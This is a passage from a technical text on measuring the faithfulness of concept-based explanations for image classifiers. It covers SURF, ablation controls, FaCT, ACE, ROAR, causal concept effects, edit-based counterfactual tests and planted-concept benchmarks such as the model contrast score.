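A completeness score needs a rule for turning concepts back into an output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) calls this rule a surrogate and argues that a flexible surrogate can make a bad explanation look faithful.

With enough concepts, even meaningless ones can be complete. Take the class score $2a_1 + a_2$ again and two arbitrary directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The amounts along them are $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$, and

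$$1.5(a_1 + a_2) + 0.5(a_1 - a_2) = 2a_1 + a_2$$

so a surrogate that may choose its own weights recovers the class score exactly. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same weakness in networks that predict the class from a layer of named concepts. If that layer is large enough, a final linear step can reproduce the original predictions even when the concept weights are random.

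Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), doesn't let the surrogate learn anything. It multiplies the amount of each concept by the importance that the explanation gives it, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score for class $i$, $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of its concept $k$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. This is roughly the calculation a reader would do in their head. SURF then compares the predicted scores with the network's scores for every class. Its probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the error is 0.3.

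Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three explanations of known quality, all for a ResNet-50. The first used the weights of the network's final layer, so it was perfect. The second kept those directions but gave them random importances. The third had random directions and random importances. They compared SURF with completeness and with the measure from ICE, an earlier factorisation method. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them to the original network. The table shows the probability error, which should rise from left to right.

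| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness surrogate | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE surrogate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. The completeness surrogate did worst on the perfect explanation, matching the network's top prediction for 9.0% of images, compared with 97.6% when the concepts were random.

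The 9.0% is strange, because the perfect explanation contains the class scores (apart from a constant), and a well-trained surrogate should be able to use them. Poor training may explain part of it. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the surrogate with a different loss, its match on the random concepts dropped from 97.6% to 6.1%. Because the result depended so heavily on how they trained the surrogate, a single completeness score shouldn't be treated as a property of the concepts.

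They then used SURF to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class. The methods were CRAFT, ICE, a sparse autoencoder, MCD and HU-MCD (which describe each concept with several directions instead of one), ConceptSHAP (the method of Yeh and colleagues) and CDISCO (which uses another kind of factorisation).

| Method | Probability error | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
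| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, although the ranking of the other methods changed.

Some methods' low ranks are weaker evidence against them than they appear. CRAFT finds concepts from images of one class, but SURF also tests them on images of all the other classes. Someone who only wants to know why a picture of a chain saw got that label may not mind if the chain saw concepts give wrong results on a picture of a lobster. Also, CRAFT measures importance as a share of variance and ICE measures it as a TCAV score, and neither measure was designed as a multiplier. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the final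 layer's weights along each direction, which are the right multipliers, and this choice may account for part of MCD's lead.

How much of the output an explanation should recover depends partly on its purpose. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose between matching all the class scores and matching only the predicted class. The paper uses 16 concepts to explain a classifier that sorts scenes into 16 groups. The explanation fitted to all the scores had an average distance from the network's output of 1.26 if the concepts could take any value and 2.95 if they could only be present or absent. Fitting it to the predicted class alone raised these distances to 9.81 and 12.59. An explanation can therefore match the network's predicted class but poorly reproduce the scores of the other classes.

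SURF works only at the final linear layer. For concepts tested earlier in the network, such as RLPO's in GoogLeNet, a weighted sum can't reproduce the rest of the computation, and ablation remains the more direct test.

### Where ablation breaks

The most general objection to ablation is that it can create activations that no image produces. Setting the stripes in image D to zero gave activations of (0.64, −0.48). If the layer cannot output negative numbers, the score of −2.47 was computed from activations the network will never have. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests partly for this reason. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature.

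Most of this evidence concerns changes to the input, and Kumar and Ahuja argue that it also applies to activations. They leave deletion measures out of their comparison, so they don't show how often the problem changes a result. It's still wise to replace the concept's component with a value from real images without the concept, and to check how far the new activations lie from any that real images produce.

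Correlated concepts also make ablation results hard to interpret. If the vectors for stripes and savannah grass overlap, removing stripes removes some of the grass, so the fall in the class score can't be attributed to stripes alone. Removing grass first and then ablating what is left of stripes gives a lower figure, which measures only the effect distinctive to stripes. If the two concepts always occur together in the pictures, no calculation can separate them.

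Ablation can also miss a concept that the network uses. The network may have a backup pathway, which is another way to reach the same answer, as when the mane kept the class score at 5 after the stripes were removed. The layer may also represent stripes in more than one direction, or later layers may reconstruct them from the remaining edges. A useful check is to train a new linear classifier on the ablated activations. If it can still tell striped images from others, the removal was incomplete, and a small change in the class score is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use stripes.

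And a large effect doesn't confirm the concept's name, since a "striped" vector may mostly represent close-ups.

### What to compare the effect with

Removing almost anything may lower the class score a little, so the effect of removing a concept needs a comparison. Removing a random direction is a poor comparison because it usually changes the activations too little. In a layer with 512 activations, the component of an image's activations along a random direction is usually only about 1/√512, or 4%, of their length. If the length is 20 and the stripe component is 6, removing stripes moves the activations by 6, while removing a random direction moves them by about 0.9. Removing stripes could lower the score more simply because it changes the activations more.

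The control should therefore move the activations by the same distance along a random direction $u$ of length 1:

$$a'_u = a - (a \cdot v)\,u$$

If the stripe component is moved to a value other than zero, the control should use that smaller distance. Random CAVs are a better source of $u$ than a random number generator. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a direction along which the activations of real photographs never vary makes a weak comparison. Repeating the control for many directions gives a null distribution for the effect.

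Unrelated real concepts are a stricter comparison than random directions. Suppose removing stripes lowers the zebra score by 4, and removing any of 99 random directions by the same distance lowers it by at most 1. If removing "brick" by that distance lowers it by 3.8, the network may just be sensitive to losing any coherent visual pattern. The experimenter should also look at other classes. If removing stripes hurts "teapot" as much as "zebra", the removal has damaged the network in general and is weak evidence about how it recognizes zebras.

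### Building the concepts into the network

FaCT, the model that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built, computes its answer from the concepts, so nobody has to invent a surrogate afterwards.

It combines two components. A sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network rewrites the activations of each image patch as a sum of at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network receives only the rewritten activations, so no leftover can influence the answer. The other component is a type of layer called B-cos, which has no constant terms and computes

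$$\text{output} = (w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|^{B-1}$$

where $w$ has length 1, $\cos(w, x)$ is the cosine similarity between $w$ and the input $x$, and $B$ sets how strongly the layer favours inputs that point the same way as $w$. For any one image the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A chain of such layers is also a weighted sum, which lets FaCT split a class score exactly into contributions from concepts. In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

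Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't measure the effect of ablating each input. Suppose $B = 2$, $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the inputs are (4, 3). The cosine is 0.96, the output is 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.61, and each input contributes 2.30. Removing the second input lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. The output falls by 3.17, more than the 2.30 that the second input contributed, because removing it also lowers the effective weight on the first input.

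FaCT therefore still needs a deletion test, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran one. Deleting concepts in order of their contribution lowered the top class score and the overall accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by Sobol indices or gradients. At one early layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. This small group contributed to every decision, so it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. When the researchers protected the group from deletion, FaCT's ordering still performed better than the other two.

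On ImageNet, accuracy was less than 3% below that of B-cos networks without the concept step. This doesn't include any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network in place of an ordinary one. Other designs can lose more accuracy. Shi and colleagues propose a model that compares an image with a class name concept by concept. When trained for the task, it averaged 3.94% below the CLIP model it builds on, and it averaged 9.84% below CLIP on classes it had not been trained for.

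In FaCT's user study, 38 volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could find a meaning in concepts, each shown as the ten images that activated it most. They found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than single channels of a B-cos network. Adding heat maps that showed where each concept occurred raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on average. However, the published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts chosen for their low ratings would tend to score higher with a second group of raters even without the maps, so the maps' effect may be smaller than the measured increase.

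The study measured whether people could interpret the concepts, which concerns plausibility. The evidence for faithfulness comes from the design and the deletion test, and neither checks whether the concepts' names are accurate. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic tool to label the concepts behind a basketball picture that FaCT had misclassified as volleyball. The labels "balls" and "jerseys" fit the images well, but a concept that they describe as limbs got the label "flexible", even though they had picked the best of three suggestions.

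FaCT also can't explain a classifier that is already in use. A hospital could replace its scanner software with a FaCT model, but the new model's concepts would not explain the old one's decisions.

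## Removing or adding a concept in the image

Experimenters can also test a classifier by editing the photographs instead of the network. They take the stripes out of a zebra picture, run the classifier on both versions and compare the class scores. This works on a classifier that a hospital already uses, and it doesn't depend on the CAV. If the "striped" CAV mostly represents close-ups, ablating it measures the effect of close-ups, but painting over the stripes still removes the stripes. An edit also affects every pathway through the network, while ablation at one layer can miss a second direction that carries the same concept.

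The weak point is now the edited image, because something has to replace the stripes and it is hard to do that without changing anything else.

### Cutting photographs into concepts

The simplest edit is to blank part of the picture out. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, did this with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds concepts by cutting up photographs of a class:

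1. ACE takes 50 photographs of the class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Large segments tend to show whole objects, and small ones show parts or textures. This gives 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 for the class.
2. It stretches each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It groups segments with similar activations and drops those far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group is a concept.
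4. It gives each concept a TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3 for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For "police van", the tyres and the police logo were among the top concepts, while the asphalt was unimportant. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them, which explains how the network could have learned to use jerseys but doesn't show that it did. Schrouff and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ball had the largest effect.

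To check the TCAV ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues changed 1,000 new photographs from the same classes. They split each photograph into segments as before and assigned each segment to the nearest concept. To find the smallest sufficient set of concepts, they added concepts in order of importance until the network recognised the class. To find the smallest destroying set, they removed concepts in the same order until the network got the class wrong. The top five concepts were enough to recover roughly 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right.

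These effects are large, but they are measured against the number of concepts rather than the area those concepts cover. Five concepts can cover most of a photograph, particularly if one of them is the whole animal. Removing an equal area from other parts of the image would show how much of the effect came from the choice of concepts.

Ghorbani and colleagues also made 100 images per class by pasting segments of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, including "zebra", and more than 40% for over half the classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the network can label an image "zebra" from patches of zebra skin without the animal's outline, though it could still rely on the outline when a photograph contains one. The patches came from photographs of zebras, so they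 also contain colour, fur and bits of anatomy along with the stripes.

The human tests had 30 participants. When shown six segments, one from a different concept, they picked the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When they compared four segments of one concept with four random segments of the same class, they judged the concept's segments more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described the concept in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. ACE's concepts are therefore coherent and fairly easy to name. This is evidence of plausibility, since the participants knew nothing about how Inception-V3 used the concepts.

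### Holes in the picture

Blanking out the regions that show a concept produces a photograph unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be the missing concept or the unfamiliar blank regions.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered images look unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held enough information to classify most of the photographs, so most of the original drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

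Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). Given a method that ranks pixels by importance, ROAR blanks the top-ranked pixels in both the training and the test photographs, trains five networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are blanked. They also tested retraining on an artificial example with 16 input features, of which four were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if those features mattered, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. On real photographs, many popular methods for ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

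A concept version would remove stripes from all the training photographs and train again. But this tests a different model. Suppose the original network recognises zebras by their stripes and ignores their manes. A network that never sees stripes may learn to use the mane and do just as well. The result would show that the task doesn't require stripes, even though the original network depended on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they want to explain. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative, because it means the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network too.

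Even a fall in accuracy after retraining can mislead. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of important pixels without using the network, so the blurring couldn't add any information about it. One kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons and another did so in 76. They attribute this to the shape of the deleted area. On bird photographs, blanking half the pixels at random left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, but blanking a single random rectangle of the same total area left them with 28%. Concepts usually occupy solid patches, so deleting almost any concept could look damaging by this measure.

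Blanking out a concept can also leave information about it in the image. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a classifier can use the shape or texture of the replacement patch to infer what was removed. If a zebra is blanked out, for instance, the blank area is still shaped like a zebra. RLPO's deletion test, which removed the whole animal to test "stripes", has the same flaw.

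### The causal concept effect

A better edit would change the concept and leave a normal photograph behind. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define what such edits should measure. The causal concept effect is the classifier's average output with the concept set to present, minus its average output with the concept set to absent:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

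Here $f(I)$ is the output for image $I$, such as the probability of "zebra", and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The term $do$ means the experimenter sets the concept and keeps everything else in the picture fixed. Without it, the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain the concept with photographs that don't, and those also differ in other ways.

That observational comparison is misleading when there is confounding, meaning that the concept tends to appear together with something else that affects the output. Suppose a network has to tell 100 horizontal bars from 100 vertical ones. Sixty of the horizontal bars and 40 of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green. A perfect network that ignores colour outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one. Its average output is 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green bars, so colour appears to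 have an effect of 0.2. But repainting a bar doesn't change the network's output, so the CaCE is 0.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars with these proportions. The observational comparison gave 0.21, the TCAV score for colour was 0.76, and the true CaCE was 0.00. In a more extreme version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still ignored colour, but the TCAV score rose to 1.0. Goyal and colleagues attribute the high scores to the correlation between colour and class. Since most red bars were horizontal, a CAV for "red" could easily have picked up "horizontal". The TCAV score also depends only on the sign of each slope, so slopes too small to change any prediction would have been enough to raise it.

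### Drawing the missing picture

Recoloring a bar on a computer is easy, but a real photograph has no counterpart that differs only in the concept. Goyal and colleagues generated such counterparts with a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder produces an image from such a list. Both networks also receive the image's class and a label indicating whether the concept is present.

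The image pairs were made in two ways. The decoder-only method draws two images from the same random list of numbers, one with the concept label set to 1 and the other with it set to 0. The encoder-decoder method compresses a real image, flips its concept label and draws the altered version. In both cases, the classifier runs on the two images, and the differences in its output are averaged over many pairs.

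They checked the estimates on three kinds of image for which they could compute the true effect: the coloured bars, handwritten digits in different colours, and photographs of bathrooms and showers with a cut-out object, such as a dog, pasted on. They trained a network to tell the bathrooms from the showers. The table gives results for the bars and the rooms, and its first column shows the share of each class's training images that were red or contained the object.

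| Training images | True CaCE | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Observational | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

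The decoder-only estimates are all close to the true effects, while the observational comparison always gives estimates that are too high. TCAV uses a different scale, on which 0.5 means no effect, so a score of 0.96 can't be compared directly with an effect of 0.39. But the TCAV scores hardly help a reader distinguish the network that ignored colour from those that used it.

On the digits, both methods came within 0.005 of the true effect. On the bars and rooms, the encoder-decoder method did much worse, and for one network its estimate was almost zero when the true effect was 0.39. Perhaps the numbers that the encoder extracts from a red bar still encode some of its redness, so the decoder draws a reddish bar even after the label changes. The encoder-decoder method also compares a real image with a generated one, so any flaw in the drawing counts as part of the concept's effect, whereas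 the decoder-only method compares two generated images, and flaws common to both tend to cancel.

Goyal and colleagues trained networks to classify real photographs of faces from CelebA as male or female, and measured the effect of blonde hair. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training set were blonde, the encoder-decoder estimate was 0.51 and the observational comparison gave 0.75. The true effect is unknown, so they used an estimate from StarGAN, a generative model that changes hair colour convincingly, as a stand-in. That estimate was 0.52. Its agreement with the encoder-decoder estimate is weaker evidence than the table, because the StarGAN estimate also comes from comparing real photographs with generated ones and could share the encoder-decoder's errors.

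The autoencoder learns from photographs in which concepts occur together, so it can pick up the confounding it is meant to remove. For example, it may add a car when it is used to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and in a test on coloured digits the effect averaged 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. Changing a dummy concept that they had added at random should have almost no effect, and the effect was 0.003. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right. The dummy concept had no correlation with the digits, so it couldn't be used to test whether the autoencoder mixes up concepts that occur together.

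### Editing by instruction

Experimenters can now tell an image-editing model what to change. For each of the 41 concepts described earlier, Astolfi and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 edit the 50 photographs paired with that concept, using one fixed instruction to remove the concept completely and keep the image otherwise as similar as possible. They then ran four classifiers on the originals and the edited copies. Generating the edits, along with the concept pictures from the same model, took under eight hours and cost about $150. These edits produced the correlation described earlier between the fall in a concept's importance and the fall in class probability.

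Other methods use edits to produce the explanation as well as to test it. *GIFT* (2024) generates altered images that change a classifier's decision. A vision-language model describes the differences in words, and a language model combines the descriptions into general hypotheses, such as that the classifier relies on a particular feature. *GIFT* then edits new images to test each hypothesis. *V-CECE* makes step-by-step edits with a diffusion model, without access to the classifier's internals, and reports a gap between the changes that matter to people and those that matter to the networks.

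*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a language-model agent to form and test hypotheses about what a model relies on. To test whether a teddy-bear detector depends on classroom settings, the agent requests one set of pictures that should score high if it does and another that should score low. It revises its hypothesis when the scores don't match its predictions, for up to ten rounds. A wrong prediction counts against even a plausible explanation. But the pictures in the two sets also differ in other ways, so this method separates correlated concepts less well than editing one photograph at a time.

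*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in writing. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites, an image editor alters one of them, and the original model answers again. A language model then judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the change. On 120 questions, five models scored between 0.435 and 0.674, where 1 is fully consistent.

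The experiment's design carries over to image classifiers, but its scores do not, because they partly measure how well the models write about pictures and a classifier writes no explanation. The concept generator's list can replace the written explanation, and each concept becomes an instruction to the image editor. A classifier outputs numbers, so the experiment no longer needs a language model to judge answers. This removes a source of error, since replacing the language model that extracted the features and judged the answers lowered one model's score from 0.674 to 0.555.

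A later version, *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), also checks the edits themselves. It locates the object to be changed and accepts an edit only if more than 10% of the pixels inside that region change and fewer than 30% of those outside it do. An edit that altered a quarter of the background would pass, which is too lenient for measuring the effect of a single concept. *EDCT-Bench* also no longer assumes that every edit should change the answer, since a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still correctly answer "car" when the headlights are removed. As with ablation, an unchanged score doesn't prove that a classifier didn't use the concept, so the experimenter should also remove the likely substitutes, separately and together.

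### Subtracting the damage done by the editor

An image editor may also soften textures, shift colours or redraw an edge when it removes or adds a concept, and a classifier can react to any of these changes. A sham edit, which uses the same editor on the same region but leaves the concept in place, measures that reaction.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a golf ball on a lawn a probability of 0.90 for "golf ball". The editor replaces the grass with bare ground, and the probability falls to 0.50. For the sham edit, the editor replaces the grass with other grass, and the probability falls to 0.80. The edit with the concept removed cost 0.40, but 0.10 of that came from editing alone:

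$$(0.90 - 0.50) - (0.90 - 0.80) = 0.80 - 0.50 = 0.30$$

The experimenter should credit the grass with 0.30, the difference between the classifier's scores for the two edited pictures. The original photograph's score of 0.90 cancels out. The advantage of drawing both pictures with the decoder is that the experimenter can compare them directly.

The subtraction assumes that the damage from editing and the effect of the concept are additive, and whether they are depends on the scale. In log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the three values are 2.20, 0 and 1.39. The grass then accounts for 1.39 of the total fall of 2.20, or 63%, compared with 75% on the probability scale. Experimenters should choose one scale before seeing the results.

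A sham edit can also change the image too little or too much. If the editor barely alters the grass, the sham leaves out most of the damage that a real removal causes, and the test overstates the concept's effect. If the editor blurs the grass until it no longer looks like grass, the sham removes part of the concept, and the test understates its effect.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses an image editor on 500 images, either to remove an object or to reproduce the picture without changes, and measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. Removing an object moved them by 0.061 more than reproducing the picture did (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.081). This is good evidence that the traces the editor leaves in any image it produces don't explain the whole effect. It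 doesn't rule out damage that arises only when the editor has to fill a gap, because reproducing a picture leaves no gap to fill. The model tested was a vision-language model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to classifiers.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a stricter set of controls for image classifiers. Its sham edit applies the same editing process to the same region but preserves the visual cue. Another control edits a ring just outside the cue, and a third edits random regions of equal size that don't contain it. If an image has no suitable region, the researchers leave it out of that comparison rather than use a smaller region. The medical study mentioned above also varies the editing tool. If an effect appears with one editor and disappears with another, the editor is the more likely cause.

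### When the edit changes the right answer

Moving a golf ball to bare ground doesn't change what it is, but removing a zebra's stripes may, at least in a photograph, so a classifier that stops calling it a zebra has not made a mistake. Astolfi and colleagues tested several edits of this second kind, removing "honeycombed" from pictures of honeycomb, "stone" from stone walls and "sphere" from golf balls. Even an ideal classifier should become less confident after these edits, so a large fall in confidence does not indicate a fault.

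The fall in the zebra score can still show that the classifier depends on stripes if the editor removed only the stripes. But an editor trained on many images of horses and very few of plain zebras may respond to "remove the stripes" by drawing a horse, with a longer mane and smaller ears. The score then falls partly because of the mane and ears, and a sham edit that redraws the zebra with stripes won't correct for this. Someone who doesn't know the experiment's purpose should compare the pictures and list everything that changed.

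Sometimes the extra changes are intended. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a face older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, because the method follows a model of how these features depend on age. This measures the total effect of age, including its effect through grey hair. An edit that adds wrinkles but keeps the hair brown measures a narrower effect. Both measurements can be useful, but they can differ greatly, so a study that reports "the effect of age" has to specify which one it measured.

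Goyal and colleagues note a related limit to their definition, which assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. This may fail for mutually exclusive concepts. A zebra's coat without stripes has to be plain white, plain brown or spotted, and, as with ablation, how far the classifier's score falls may depend on the replacement. Trying several shows whether the score falls because the stripes are gone or only because the new coat is brown.

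Adding a concept often avoids the problem of changing the image's true class. For example, a horse with stripes painted on it is still a horse. Suppose the stripes raise the classifier's probability of "zebra" from 0.02 to 0.60, while equally bold spots painted on the same horse raise it only to 0.05. The experimenter can then attribute the difference of 0.55 to the stripes, and no change in the animal's class justifies that difference.

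## Testing the methods on models whose reasons are known

A TCAV score may indicate that stripes matter to a zebra classifier while edited photographs suggest that they don't. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows which result is right. Researchers can instead test the methods on a planted-concept model, a classifier built so that they know which concepts it relies on. A method that names the wrong concept for this model has failed, even if its pictures look sensible.

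Suppose a researcher trains two classifiers to tell zebras from horses and draws a small yellow star in the corner of some training photographs. In the first classifier's training set, every zebra photograph has a star and no horse photograph does. In the second's, half the photographs of each animal have one. The researcher confirms that the first classifier relies on the star and the second ignores it, then runs the explanation method on both with the same test photographs and the same class name, "zebra".

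A correct method should give "star" a high importance for the first classifier and none for the second. A method that picks concepts because they suit the word "zebra", or because they appear in photographs of zebras, will return the same concepts for both. Those concepts would probably include stripes, which may well be right for the second classifier, so testing only that classifier could miss the problem.

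### Captions written into the pictures

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment much like this when they introduced TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. At 0% noise, the caption always named the right class. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

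The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out what it relied on. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the picture. Accuracy stayed high for cabs at every noise level, but for cucumbers it rose with the noise, which suggests that the networks relied on the picture instead of the caption only when the caption was unreliable.

They then made one CAV from pictures of the class and another from captions with all the other pixels shuffled. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. The picture concept scored high for cabs at every noise level, and its score for cucumbers rose with the noise. A method that ignored the network could not have produced that rise, because the class name and the photographs were the same each time.

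The result for cabs also shows why researchers have to check what a model learned. At 0% noise the caption always matched the class, yet the network still relied on the picture. A researcher who assumed that the network used the planted caption would have counted TCAV's correct answer as an error.

Kim and colleagues describe their ground truth as approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify from the picture alone, but a network that can do this could still use captions when they are present. A photograph without a caption also looks unlike the training images, which may account for part of any fall in accuracy. Putting the caption "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would help show whether the caption or the picture determines the label. The concepts are also very broad, and it is much easier to tell a caption from the rest of the picture than to tell stripes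 from a mane.

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed them maps for the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. In each of six tasks, a participant saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

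This is good evidence that people can misread saliency maps without noticing. But the comparison with TCAV isn't quite fair, because nobody tested how well people interpret TCAV scores. The researchers also chose the two concepts that TCAV compared, while the participants had to work out the answer from coloured pixels.

### The colour of a bar

Schrouff and colleagues got a less favourable result with simpler images, each showing a red or green bar, horizontal or vertical, on a noisy black background. They trained a small three-layer network to predict the bar's orientation. Colour was independent of orientation, so it didn't help with the prediction, and the network classified every test image correctly.

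They also confirmed that the network ignored colour. They gave it each test bar in both colours and measured the difference in its output. Over the test set, the difference averaged 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point.

Yet colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers, even after a correction for the number of layers and concepts. This is stronger evidence against TCAV than the high colour scores that Goyal and colleagues reported for similar bars, because colour and orientation were correlated in their images but not in these.

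This probably happens because TCAV does not account for the size of each sensitivity. Training does little to remove a sensitivity to colour that is too small to change the network's answers.

A more accurate CAV would not have prevented the error, because linear classifiers could already classify colour perfectly from all three layers. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a second network on the same images to predict colour. Orientation was hard to classify from that network, and its vectors scored between 51 and 59, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A permutation test would probably screen out orientation in the colour network, but not colour in the orientation network.

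They checked the network by changing the bars in the images rather than the activations. This matters because moving the activations across the CAV's boundary is not the same as repainting the bar. They found that an image can look the same as the original and get the same prediction even though its activations lie on the opposite side of that boundary.

### The model contrast score

With two networks trained on the same images, researchers can measure how well a method tells them apart. Schrouff and colleagues use the model contrast score (MCS), which Yang and Kim introduced in 2019:

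$$\text{MCS} = \text{TCAV}(F_1) - \max_k \text{TCAV}_k(F_2)$$

$F_1$ is a network that has the concept as one of its classes, and $F_2$ is a network for which the concept is irrelevant. The first term is the concept's score for its own class. The second is the highest score it gets for any class $k$ of $F_2$. Both use only images that the network classifies correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the method.

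For ordinary TCAV, the ideal MCS is 0.5, because the concept "vertical" should score 1 in the orientation network, where it matters, and 0.5 in the colour network, where it has no effect. Schrouff and colleagues calculated the MCS many times with resampled images, both for TCAV and for their own measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which takes the size of the effect into account. The MCS for ICS has no fixed ideal, but larger values are better.

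| Concept | Layer | TCAV: median MCS (95% interval) | ICS: median MCS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | First | 0.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.36 (0.31–0.41) |
| Orientation | Second | 0.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.33 (0.27–0.39) |
| Orientation | Third | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.42 (0.37–0.48) |
| Colour | First | 0.93 (0.00–1.00) | 0.41 (0.33–0.47) |
| Colour | Second | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.45 (0.38–0.50) |
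| Colour | Third | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.56 (0.46–0.64) |

None of TCAV's medians is near 0.5, and five of the six intervals run from 0 to 1. An MCS of 1 is as wrong as an MCS of 0, because it means the concept scored 0 in the network that doesn't use it, which a user would read as a strong negative influence. ICS separated the two networks in every layer.

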